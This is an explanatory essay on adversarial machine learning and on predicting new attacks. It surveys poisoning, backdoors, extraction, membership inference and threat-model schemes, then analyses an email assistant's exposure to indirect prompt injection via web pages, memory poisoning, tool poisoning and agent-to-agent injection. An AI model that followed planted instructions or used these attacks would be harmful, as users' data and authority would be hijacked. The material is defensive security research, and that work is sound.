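# Predicting the next kinds of attack on machine-learning systems

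## Attacks on learning systems and the threat models that describe them

Machine learning derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of written rules. Spam filters, face-recognition systems, malware scanners and chatbots all depend on it, and all have adversaries, people who gain when the program makes a mistake, gives away information or follows the wrong person's instructions. Researchers call the study of attacks on such systems adversarial machine learning, and Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace it to work on spam filters in 2004. Defenders want to predict the next attacks because a defence that arrives after an attack protects only the later victims. Most predictions extend a description of present attackers.

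A learning system consists of a model and the data, software, tools and people around it. An attacker may get in through any of these, and the model is seldom the only target.

### How a model learns and where an attacker can reach it

Take a filter that separates spam from legitimate email. Its developers gather a training set of messages, each with a label, and search for a function f that assigns the right labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the search as

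f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

In this formula, x is a message and y its label, the sum runs over the training set, and the loss ℓ measures how far the function's answer is from the label. The term ρ grows with the complexity of the function, which discourages functions that merely memorise the examples. The parameter λ sets the weight of ρ. After training, the filter applies f* to incoming mail. Many filters also retrain periodically on newer mail.

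All this assumes stationarity, meaning that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Attackers break this assumption on purpose. They can write mail unlike anything in the training set, and if the filter retrains, they can also write part of the next training set.

Developers pre-train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune them on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. In use, the model receives a single text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and often documents that other software has just fetched. When the model works as an agent, software turns its output into actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, and feeds the results back as more text.

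*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers partly by what they control. An attacker may control some of the training data, with or without the labels; the model's parameters, for instance by offering a doctored model file for download; the source code of the training software; or the inputs to the finished model. An attacker with none of these may still have query access, an ordinary customer's ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. For language models, the taxonomy adds resource control, the ability to edit a document or web page that the model will read later. Any of these attacks can do more harm when the model uses tools, because the model can then act on a wrong output.

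### The basic attack classes

Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. Spammers do this when they misspell words that a filter counts as suspicious. Researchers defeated a road-sign classifier the same way, by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker can send a spam filter junk mail full of ordinary business vocabulary, so that the filter associates those words with spam after its next retraining. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues cite face-recognition systems that researchers poisoned so that a pair of sunglasses or earrings caused an error. An attacker who plants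 a backdoor in training data must act both during training and later, when presenting the trigger.

Some attackers try to get information from a model without changing its behaviour. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training another model on the answers. A customer of a paid online classifier might do this to avoid the fee. Attackers often use the copy for a further purpose. For example, researchers evaded the email protection system made by the security company Proofpoint by training a substitute model, studying its weaknesses and applying what they learned to the real product.

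A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. One widely used method relies on the fact that training lowers the model's loss on its training examples. The attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples.

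Prompt injection affects only models that take instructions in ordinary language. These models receive the developer's instructions and all other text through the same channel, so they can treat text that should be data as a command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a shop's customer might type a message that gets the shop's chatbot to disregard its system prompt and reveal it. When the aim is to get output that the developer has restricted, the attack is usually called a jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, an attacker might add a sentence to a web page saying that any visiting assistant has no permission to use its search tool. The assistant then stops searching, which harms the user, who never saw the sentence.

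### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can control. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) set out all three so that a designer can simulate the attacker in a what-if analysis before the system goes into use.

The attacker's goal covers the kind of damage and how selective it is. An attacker might want one particular message to get through, or any message. For systems with more than two possible answers, Biggio and Roli also distinguish attackers who need one specific wrong answer, such as a face being matched to a particular employee, from those who accept any wrong answer.

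An attacker's knowledge can cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, a black-box attacker can do little more than submit queries, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. As Biggio and Roli point out, a person attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training set contained animals. Defenders often assume a white-box attacker, even when they doubt that one exists, because that is the worst case.

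The attacker's capability is the easiest part of a threat model to leave vague. The description has to specify which data the attacker can alter, how much of it, and under what constraints. For example, malware must still run after its author disguises it, and an advertisement must remain readable to sell anything.

The best-known early scheme for sorting attacks comes from Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, who proposed three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter training, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and look for weaknesses in the result. Security violation separates integrity attacks, where something hostile passes as harmless, from availability attacks, where errors become so common that the system is useless. Specificity runs from targeted attacks on one point or a few to indiscriminate attacks on a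 broad class. Two options on each axis make eight kinds of attack. For a spam filter, Barreno and colleagues later filled in the scheme with hypothetical cases:

| | Integrity: spam gets in | Availability: wanted mail gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | The attacker sends innocent messages that share their words with a coming spam campaign, and the retrained filter lets the campaign through | The attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail |
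| Exploratory | The spammer swaps suspicious words for rarer synonyms | The spammer forges the victim's address as the sender of a campaign, and bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's inbox |

Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version. For example, a merchant might want a rival to miss one particular order (targeted) or all its mail (indiscriminate).

The 2006 scheme had no category for membership inference or model extraction. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added privacy as a kind of violation and acknowledged that the original scheme had not captured it. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues also list misuse, in which the attacker aims to bypass the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce. Someone who tries to predict attacks by working through every combination of a scheme's categories will still miss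 any attack for which the scheme has no category.

### An email filter, and later an email assistant

Suppose a firm runs a spam filter modelled on SpamBayes, a real program that Barreno and colleagues attacked in experiments. The filter splits each message into words and other short strings, scores each string by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, and combines the scores. It then uses two thresholds to classify the message as legitimate, unsure or spam. Every week the filter retrains on all the mail the firm has received. The threat model for this filter is as follows.

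Three kinds of outsider have a reason to attack the filter. A spammer wants advertisements to reach the staff. A competitor wants the firm to miss customers' orders. A snoop wants to find out who writes to the firm and about what, and might infer this from how the filter treats particular words.

The firm assumes, as is standard in security, that all the attackers know the learning algorithm. They have not seen the training mail, but they know what language the firm's customers write in and can estimate the likely vocabulary from public text. They get little feedback unless one of them has an account behind the same filter.

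The attackers can send as much email as they can afford, with any content and under forged sender addresses. They cannot change other people's messages, the filter's code or its parameters. Their messages enter the weekly training set. They cannot set the labels, although a message that looks like spam will presumably be labeled as spam. The spammer is also constrained by the need for the disguised advertisement to persuade someone to buy.

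Barreno and colleagues tested how much damage this seemingly weak attacker could do by poisoning SpamBayes with messages that contained very long lists of words. They trained the filter on about 1,000 messages, half of them spam. Without an attack, it classified 97% of legitimate mail correctly. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, roughly ten messages, the figure fell to 66% for a word list from an English dictionary and to 47% for a list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old internet discussion network, which also contained slang and frequent misspellings. They also cite a 1993 theoretical bound by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, under which an attacker who freely controls a fraction β of the training examples can in general keep a learner from reliably reaching an error rate of ε once β is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a 5% error rate, this is a little under 5% of the data,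 much more than the 1% at which SpamBayes broke down.

Suppose the firm replaces the filter with an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads each message in full, remembers notes from one week to the next, and sends replies on behalf of the staff. The outsiders can still only send email. The threat model above covers misspelt advertisements, but it has no entry for a message whose text works as an instruction, a false note that stays in memory, or a reply that leaks the firm's information.

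### Possible, used and harmful

"This attack is coming" can mean that the attack is possible, that someone will use it, or that it will do a lot of harm. These three claims need different evidence, but people easily confuse them.

The SpamBayes result shows that a few messages can wreck a filter of that design if the filter trains on them, but not whether spammers will bother to send them. Huang and colleagues noted in 2011 that spammers' known attacks tended to be evasion, by disguising spam or adding innocent content, and that they had studied poisoning because they found it "more compelling". Researchers can reasonably choose a topic for that reason, but their choice is a poor guide to what criminals will do.

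Whether attackers use a method depends on their alternatives and incentives. Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning components of systems, and suspected that anyone who wants to take down a service without touching its training has easier ways to do it. Attackers later used poisoning against email filters. Vassilev and colleagues describe several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter. The SpamBayes experiments had studied the same class of attack, but they aimed to block legitimate mail, whereas the Gmail attackers wanted their own malicious mail to get through. Biggio and colleagues hold that nobody can predict how many attacks, or which kinds, a classifier will face in operation.

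How much harm an attack does depends heavily on the defence. Barreno and colleagues later added a check to SpamBayes that trains small filters with and without each new message and discards any message that clearly makes them worse. The check caught all the word-list messages, and accuracy on legitimate mail returned to 95%. It was much less effective against a targeted version of the attack, in which the attacker guesses the words of one email that the victim is due to receive. Even when the attacker had guessed every word, the check removed only a quarter of the attack messages, and 66% of the target emails were still marked as spam. With this check in place, a forecast of serious harm from "poisoning" would have been right about the targeted attack but wrong about the word-list attack. The number of emails sent in the Gmail campaigns does not show how much damage they did.

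### New classes and new variants

Forecasts also differ in how new the predicted attack is. An attack class is a group of attacks that share an entry point and work for the same reason. A variant keeps both and changes only the details. Spammers have produced a long run of variants of one class, evasion, in which the attacker alters the message at the time of use. They misspelt suspicious words and added innocent ones. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 they began putting the message inside an attached picture, where text filters could not find it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise. Each trick defeated a different piece of software, but they all worked because the filter measures something other than what the human reader sees.

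It is easy to predict that spammers will find another disguise, but this does little to help whoever builds the next filter. Predicting a new class of attack is harder and more useful, because the defender may need to protect a part of the system that had no protection before. Poisoning counted as a new class for email filters because it works through retraining, which evasion does not use.

Indirect prompt injection against the firm's assistant is harder to classify. Like ordinary spam, it arrives in the text of an incoming message, but it succeeds for a different reason, because the text works as a command and the attacker no longer needs to disguise an advertisement. By the definition above, that makes it a new class. However, Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database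 command, and a security engineer could reasonably call prompt injection a variant of that. How new an attack looks depends on how specifically one describes why it works, so a forecaster who leaves the description vague can claim success for almost anything that happens.

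## Finding new attacks by filling gaps in a threat model

An analyst can keep a forecast specific by building it from the entries of a threat model. The analyst lists what an attacker might want, know and control, picks a combination that nobody has studied, and works out what would happen. A poor list of categories or a poor rule for judging each combination will spoil the forecast.

### The what-if analysis

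Biggio and colleagues describe the usual contest over a classifier as a reactive arms race. The attacker studies the defences and finds a way past them. The designer then studies the new attack samples and retrains the classifier or adds features that detect them. Biggio and colleagues instead advocate a "proactive" arms race, in which the designer simulates attacks before release, measures the damage and adds countermeasures where it is serious. They expect this to slow the reactive race, because a real attacker then has to look harder for a weakness, but they do not measure the delay.

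The advice to anticipate attacks is compatible with their view that nobody can predict which attacks a classifier will face, because a what-if analysis yields only conditional forecasts. It estimates how much the error rate will rise if an attacker with certain knowledge and abilities turns up. The designer still has to judge whether such an attacker is realistic.

The checklist splits the attacker's knowledge into five questions and the attacker's capability into four. The answers below are for one of its three applications, an identity check that compares a fingerprint and a face with stored records. The attacker is an impostor who wants the system to accept them as a particular client.

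| Question | Answer for the impostor |
|---|---|
| Does the attacker know the training data? | Only the identity of the client |
| Does the attacker know the features? | Yes, a fingerprint and a face |
| Does the attacker know the learning algorithm and the kind of decision rule? | No |
| Does the attacker know the trained rule and its parameters? | No |
| Does the attacker get feedback from the system? | No |
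| Can the attacker influence training, or only the system in use? | Only the system in use |
| Can the attacker change the proportions of legitimate and malicious inputs? | No |
| Which inputs can the attacker control, and how many? | The impostor's own attempts |
| Which features can the attacker change, and how far? | One of the two traits, with a perfect copy |

Each set of answers defines a different attack scenario. Even if the five knowledge questions allowed only "yes" and "no", they would give 32 kinds of attacker, before counting differences in goal or capability. The checklist does not rank the scenarios, so the designer has to pick the few that seem worth simulating.

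To turn a scenario into data, the designer specifies how the attack changes the mix of inputs. Let Y be the true class of an input (legitimate or malicious), X its features, and A a variable that is true if the attacker has manipulated the input. Biggio and colleagues write the distribution under attack as

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

The designer simulates each input in three steps, first drawing its class from p(Y), then drawing whether the attacker has manipulated it from p(A | Y), and finally drawing its features from p(X | Y, A). The features come from the designer's original data if the input has not been manipulated, and from a pool of simulated attack samples if it has. The designer repeats these steps to fill a test set, a training set or both, depending on where the attack takes place, and then trains and tests the classifier as usual. Only the pool of attack samples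 depends on the application, so someone who knows the application has to work out how to make them.

In the identity check, every impostor uses a fake and no genuine user does, so the probability that A is true is 1 for malicious inputs and 0 for legitimate ones. The system computes one matching score for the fingerprint and one for the face. It then divides the likelihood of this pair of scores for a genuine user by the likelihood for an impostor, and accepts the person if the ratio reaches a threshold. Many people believed such a system was harder to fool than a single check, because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

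Biggio and colleagues tested this belief on real matching scores from 517 people. To simulate a perfect fake, they replaced each impostor's fingerprint score with that of the genuine client, and then did the same for the face. At a threshold that accepts 90% of genuine users, the system accepted 0.1% of impostors without fakes, 10% with a perfect copy of the client's face, and about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The system treats the two scores as independent, so the likelihood ratio is a product of two terms, and an excellent fingerprint match can outweigh a poor face match.

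The paper acknowledges that perfect fakes are a pessimistic assumption, so the 70% is better read as a bad case than as a forecast. Still, the result would give a designer reason not to rely on the second trait.

The other two applications also led to different design choices. Eight spam filters, built from two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes, had very similar accuracy, but one held up clearly better when the simulated spammer added or disguised words. In an intrusion detector for network traffic, the parameter setting that looked slightly better in ordinary testing became the worse one when attack samples made up only about 1% of the training data. In all three applications, however, the attack closely followed ones that other researchers had already described, so the analysis only estimated how much damage a known attack would do to a particular design.

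### Attackers who help each other

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use enumeration more ambitiously, to predict combinations of attacks that nobody has published. They study collusion, in which one attacker uses the outcome of another's attack. For example, someone trying to evade a classifier may send it many queries before one succeeds. They would normally throw away the answers to the failed queries, but someone who wants to copy the model could buy them. The paper's evidence that attackers would make such deals is mostly an analogy with other crime, such as markets where one criminal sells stolen data to another.

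The attackers can collude in two ways. A poisoner can corrupt the training data in a way that makes someone else's later attack more effective, or both attackers can target the finished model, with the second using what the first learns. Besides evasion, model extraction and membership inference, the framework includes three other attacks on privacy. Attribute inference works out a sensitive attribute of a person, such as their race. Distribution inference works out a property of the whole training set, such as the proportion of men in it. Data reconstruction recovers the training records themselves.

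To predict which attacks will help each other, Duddu and colleagues look for factors that one attack changes and another depends on. A poisoner can change three:

- the length of the training data's tail, which grows with the number of rare and unusual examples, the ones models are most prone to memorise;
- how differently the model behaves on different datasets, for instance on records inside and outside its training set;
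- how differently the model behaves on different groups of people.

Four more factors apply when both attackers target the finished model. Many attacks begin with a substitute model that the attacker trains on data of their own, and the factors describe how good those materials are:

- the quality of the attacker's data, especially its overlap with the real training data;
- how closely the distribution of that data matches the training data;
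- how closely the substitute's behaviour matches the target's;
- how closely the substitute's architecture matches the target's.

The paper draws on earlier research for two sets of arrows. One set shows whether a factor goes up or down when an attack succeeds, and the other whether an attack gets more or less effective when the factor goes up. For attacks on the finished model, every arrow points up, so a list of factors is enough:

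| Attack | Factors it improves for a partner | Factors that make it more effective |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Data quality | All four |
| Membership inference | Data quality | All four |
| Attribute inference | Data distribution | All four |
| Distribution inference | Data distribution | Data quality, behaviour, architecture |
| Data reconstruction | Data quality | All four |
| Model extraction | Behaviour, architecture | Data quality, data distribution |

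The analyst looks up which factors the first attack improves and which factors the second attack benefits from. If the two attacks share a factor and both arrows point up, the guideline predicts that collusion can work. If the arrows point in opposite directions, collusion is unlikely to help. If the attacks share no factor, the guideline makes no prediction.

Suppose a customer copies a model and passes the copy to someone who wants to know what proportion of the training data came from men. Model extraction improves two factors, behaviour and architecture, and distribution inference benefits from both, so the guideline predicts that the copy will help. It should help because the second attacker trains substitute models on data with different proportions of men and women, then checks which group of substitutes the target resembles. This comparison is more informative when the substitutes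 are otherwise close to the target.

Duddu and colleagues later add that the analyst should count only the factors that the second attacker still lacks, because an attacker who already has the target's parameters gains nothing from buying a copy.

The arrows conflict for poisoning followed by model extraction. Poisoning lengthens the tail of rare cases in the training data, and a copy of the model captures those cases badly, so poisoning should make the copy worse. The guideline therefore predicts that poisoning will not help an attacker steal the model.

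As a first check, they applied the guideline to published cases of one attack strengthening another. They found 28 papers in which poisoning helped a later attack and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helped another, and the shared factors could explain them. This support is limited because they searched for papers saying that one attack "increases" another, or similar, which would mostly turn up successes. A rule that always predicted that one attack would help another would have fitted such papers equally well.

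### Five predictions and their tests

They then tested five pairs for which they had found no earlier work. For the first pair, they tested the negative prediction that poisoning does not help model extraction. They trained some target models on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and others on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Some of the training pictures carried a backdoor trigger, a small white square. To simulate extraction, they sent between 2,500 and 25,000 other pictures to the target and trained a copy on its answers.

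With 25,000 queries and no poison, the copy agreed with the target on 89.6% of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures. At the lowest poisoning rate, agreement fell to 84.4%. On CIFAR-100 it fell much further, from 66.6% to 40.1%. With only 2,500 queries, the CIFAR-10 copies were about as faithful as before. Poisoning did not clearly help the thief in any of these comparisons, which is what the guideline predicted.

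It is less clear that the tail was the reason, because the poison also damaged the target models. Their accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.2% to 33.7% on CIFAR-100. A copy of a worse model will be less accurate whatever happens to rare cases. On CIFAR-100, the copy of the poisoned model reached 34.8%, slightly higher than the model itself. The drop in agreement is better evidence, but a badly damaged model may be harder to imitate for other reasons. The paper also gives inconsistent poisoning rates, with 0.05% to 0.2% in its text and 5% to 20% alongside its results. The size of the damage suggests that the higher figures are correct.

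The second test used the pair described above, model extraction followed by distribution inference, on two datasets of face photographs. The attacker had to decide between two possible compositions of the training set, such as 45% or 55% from one group, so guessing would be right half the time. Using substitute models trained without any help from the target, the attacker was right in 45.5% to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset and how close the two options were. Using copies extracted from the target raised accuracy to between 88% and 99%, the largest effect of the five.

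The remaining three tests used data reconstruction as the first attack. Here the first attacker could see inside the model, as a participant can in some systems where several parties train a model together. This attacker reconstructed training pictures, which the second attacker used to replace 25%, 50% or 75% of their own data.

- Distribution inference improved in every setting. The largest gain came when the attacker had to distinguish a balanced training set from one with a 90% ratio of the sexes. Accuracy on one dataset rose from 63% without reconstructed pictures to 88% with 75% replacement.
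- Attribute inference improved modestly. On a score where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it went from 69% to 74% on one dataset and from 63% to 67% on the other.
- Membership inference improved least. At a fixed, low rate of false alarms, the share of training records that the attacker identified rose from 1.5% to 3.5% on one dataset with half the data replaced, then fell back to 2.1% at 75% replacement. On the other dataset it never rose above 2.8%, from 2.5%. Since the test contained 1,000 training records, this is a gain of about three records.

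Duddu and colleagues suggest that the decline at 75% happened because inexact reconstructions act like wrongly labelled examples, and the errors add up. This is plausible, but the guideline did not predict the decline. According to the guideline, reconstruction improves the quality of the attacker's data, and nothing in the table indicates that too much reconstruction could do harm.

### How much the confirmations prove

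The table includes six attacks on a finished model, which make 30 ordered pairs. Duddu and colleagues answer "yes" for all 30. Earlier papers had already reported success for 12 of them, and Duddu and colleagues tested four of the remaining 18 predictions.

A much cruder rule, that any attack on a model helps any other, also predicts "yes" for all four. The likelihood ratio between the guideline and the cruder rule is 1 for these results, so they give no reason to prefer the guideline. They do support the idea that attacks on the same model tend to help each other, but a reader might have guessed this from the 12 published successes without knowing anything about factors.

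The guideline could only answer "yes" or "no conclusion" for these attacks, because a "no" requires two arrows that point in opposite directions and none of their arrows points down. One pair should have come out as "no conclusion", because attribute inference improves only knowledge of the data distribution, and distribution inference has no entry for that factor. The paper nevertheless lists the pair as a "yes" and states that its authors met no case without a shared factor.

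Only the poisoning prediction seriously tested the guideline. Extending the crude rule to poisoning would have implied that poisoning helps model extraction, while the guideline implied that it would not. The experiment supported the guideline, though the doubts above about the cause remain. One success is encouraging but does not establish how reliable the guideline is.

More specific predictions would allow harder tests. For example, architecture is one of the four factors, so copies that share the target's architecture should help distribution inference more than copies that don't. They did in all four comparisons, but by only 1 to 4.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. It would be more informative to rank the 14 untested pairs by expected gain and then run all of them, especially if the predictions included a few failures.

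Duddu and colleagues describe their guideline as a heuristic that relies on expert insight. They could not define an exact algorithm because researchers only partly understand how the factors interact. The guideline also rests on correlations, with no proof that the factors cause the effects. An expert must judge which factors to include and how to read the earlier papers, so two experts might fill in the table differently.

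The paper also suggests extending the guideline to chains of three or more attackers by checking each link in turn. Every pair gets a "yes", so every chain does too. There are 120 ways to put three of the six attacks in order, and a defender who received all 120 as warnings would not know where to start. This may be acceptable for planning a research programme, since each untested pair is a reasonable experiment, but a firm with a limited security budget would need to narrow the list.

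### Catalogues of known attacks

Enumeration starts from lists of known attacks. Security organisations maintain several, but these mainly record attacks rather than forecast them. The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks along five axes: the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues compiled it from an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They describe it as a starting point that is "not intended to be exhaustive" and covers concepts that have already emerged in the literature.

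An analyst could look for gaps in such a taxonomy and treat each one as a candidate attack. A gap may mean that an attack is impossible, that nobody has tried it, or that the compilers left it out or filed it elsewhere, so the analyst has to check the literature to find out which. For example, NIST's index lists model extraction under predictive systems, such as classifiers, but not under generative systems, such as chatbots. *Stealing part of a production language model*, a 2024 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that Duddu and colleagues cite, had already described such an attack before NIST published the index.

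MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the other main catalogue, ATLAS. It organises attacks by tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them), and includes case studies. Its 2020 forerunner listed only known attacks. Its compilers asked readers to send in any that were missing and warned that the list did not show which risks mattered most.

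ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Version 5.0.0, from October 2025, had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A month later, version 5.1.0 had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue has since moved to monthly releases, with much of the new material on agents and large language models. The increase in techniques between the two versions probably reflects the pace of MITRE's cataloguing more than the pace at which attackers invented new techniques.

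Since October 2025, ATLAS has also graded each technique by the evidence for it. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. These grades help forecasters by separating attacks that are possible from attacks that are in use. A forecaster could predict, for instance, that some techniques now graded "feasible" will move up. But even that lowest grade requires that somebody has made the technique work, so the scale has no place for attacks that people have only thought of.

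Some researchers look for gaps in ATLAS itself. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) combines ATLAS with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) looks for threats that appear in the incident database, the research literature or machine-learning software projects but not in ATLAS. Attacks found this way are new to ATLAS but have already been reported elsewhere.

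Other researchers use lists of known attacks to decide which ones matter most for a particular system. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, built a tool that starts with a questionnaire about the system and one chosen attacker, such as an employee or a customer. It then takes a list of attacks that the researchers prepared with an expert's help, estimates how feasible each one is against this system, looks up success rates from published experiments, and ranks the attacks by risk. They tried it on six real applications, including an email security system, and found that its rankings agreed well with those of experts. The tool therefore helps users decide which scenarios deserve attention, which the what-if checklist does not do. But it can only rank attacks on its list, and its rankings depend on what other researchers chose to study, because their experiments supply the success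 rates.

### An axis nobody has written down

All these methods search within a fixed set of categories, so they share the weakness of the 2006 scheme, whose eight kinds of attack left out membership inference. Leaving a yes-or-no question out of a scheme has the same effect as answering it "no" for every attacker. If attacks also differ in a fourth respect with two options, there are really 16 kinds, and studying the original eight will not reveal the others.

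Collusion is an example of this. Most threat models describe one attacker, who either has a piece of knowledge or lacks it. They leave out the attacker who buys the knowledge from somebody else. When Duddu and colleagues added that possibility, they found dozens of new combinations of already known attacks. The idea of considering two attackers, which led to these combinations, did not come from a table of factors.

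Their own framework has gaps of the same kind, some of them deliberate. They leave out attacks that other researchers have not studied enough to supply arrows, such as side-channel attacks, which infer a model's design from physical traces like its electromagnetic emissions, and "sponge" inputs, which make a model use far more energy and time than usual. This is reasonable for a method that depends on published results, but it means the method works best in areas that researchers have already studied. The framework also lists eight roles that an attacker might have, from the owner of the training data to the customer, but none fits an outsider who only writes a document that the finished model will later read.

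The email assistant from the previous section has this kind of attacker. Suppose the firm applies Biggio and colleagues' checklist to the assistant. The attackers do not know the training data or the parameters, and they cannot influence training. They control only their own messages, but they can write whatever they like in them. The firm can answer all nine questions correctly without mentioning that the assistant keeps notes or sends replies. The data model does not help either, because it classes each input as legitimate or malicious and measures damage in wrong classifications. It does not measure the harm done when the assistant sends a customer list to a stranger.

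The checklist suited the classifiers of 2014, which only produced a label or a score. ATLAS now has an entry for poisoning an agent's memory, so a firm consulting it today would find at least that part of the threat. But MITRE could add the entry only after somebody had thought of the attack and shown it worked. To find such an attack earlier, an analyst would have had to start from the assistant's new inputs and tools, since the existing categories did not cover them.

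## Finding new attacks by asking what a system can newly read, remember and do

Whenever developers give a system a new ability, an analyst can ask who besides the user can write to the sources it now reads, and what it can now do with the user's authority. An attack becomes possible when something an outsider wrote can trigger an action that harms the user or someone else.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, used a similar method in 2025. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, starts from five abilities that agents tend to have: acting autonomously, observing their environment, changing it, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. The team then looked for failures in both existing agents and ones that developers were still planning.

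### Four additions to the email assistant

Suppose the firm's email assistant starts out without notes or tools. It only reads incoming mail, which outsiders control, and sends replies. The firm then adds four abilities, one at a time.

| New ability | Input the attacker controls | Candidate attack class | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening web pages | The text and pictures on a page the attacker publishes | Indirect prompt injection through the page | The assistant sends customer records to an address given on the page |
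| Keeping notes from week to week | An email whose contents the assistant saves | Memory poisoning | A false bank account number for a supplier turns up in replies weeks later |
| Using third-party tools, such as a calendar or an invoicing service | A tool's description and the results it returns | Tool poisoning | The tool collects confidential data, or the assistant issues a false invoice |
| Exchanging messages with other firms' agents | Messages from an agent that the attacker runs or has hijacked | False claims of authority, or injected text that spreads from agent to agent | The assistant places orders nobody approved and passes the attack on to customers |

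Any stranger who sends an email can influence the assistant's notes, even if only the assistant has permission to write to them, because it takes notes on what it reads. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 2% of papers on threats to agents assumed direct write access to memory. Even the attacks on memory mostly used ordinary queries. A successful attacker gains what Microsoft calls "persistent influence", because the assistant keeps treating the planted note as the user's own preference.

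Inputs also include user actions such as clicks. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that the click was genuine, so any other browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email. An analyst who listed only the texts that the assistant reads would have missed this flaw.

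The table pairs each new input with a harm, but a new action can also make an old input more dangerous. Once the assistant can issue invoices, an ordinary email might trigger one. Suppose each addition brings one input that outsiders can influence and one kind of action. The original assistant has one path from an input to an action. After n additions there are (n + 1)² paths, or 25 after all four. The fourth addition creates nine of these, and eight of the nine join a new input to an old action or an old input to the new action. The analyst can cross out paths that lead to no real harm or for which an attacker has an easier alternative.

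An attack can also use several of the system's abilities. For example, a web page might cause the assistant to save a note that changes a reply weeks later. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the company's testers often combined indirect prompt injection with memory poisoning in this way during a year of attacks on deployed agents.

The analyst spends little time on what the attacker knows, although five of the nine questions in Biggio and colleagues' checklist were about it. Giving it little time seems reasonable for agents. Of the 77 threat papers in the survey that stated the attacker's access to the model, 52% assumed the attacker could only submit queries, and another 27% assumed no access at all. Shahriar and colleagues caution that such attacks are also the most convenient to study. Still, these attacks show that an outsider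 often needs only somewhere to write text that the agent will read.

### Four analogies from older computer security

Once the analyst has found a path, they can use older attacks to work out how an attacker might use it and which defences might help. The analogy is more reliable when the old and new attacks work for the same reason.

SQL injection and prompt injection both happen because data is mixed with commands. A database query has a strict grammar, so the programmer can send the command with placeholders and send the visitor's input separately. The database then never runs that input as a command. A prompt has no such grammar, so the wording of "Please forward this to accounts" doesn't show whether it is a command or part of a quoted letter.

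Developers have tried to supply the missing structure by training models to rank text by its label, with the system prompt above the user's request and the user's request above tool output. Shahriar and colleagues explain that this is a weak substitute because the software around a model often rewrites the user's request and places it in the system prompt, which gives it a rank it should not have. The agent also has to act on tool output to do its work, even though that output has the lowest rank. The analogy with SQL injection is therefore useful for predicting the attack, but it makes the repair look easier than it is.

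The two kinds of injection can also occur together. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which the attacker's words lead a model to write a harmful database query. Marked gaps do not help here, because the model writes the command itself, in valid syntax.

A program is traditionally called a **confused deputy** when it has more authority than the person making a request and is tricked into using that authority on the person's behalf. The email assistant fits this description closely, because it can read the whole mailbox, which a stranger cannot, and the stranger's email may get it to send out what it finds. Shahriar and colleagues note that an agent operating a computer through its screen inherits all the privileges of the user's session, and that its actions look the same as the user's in the logs.

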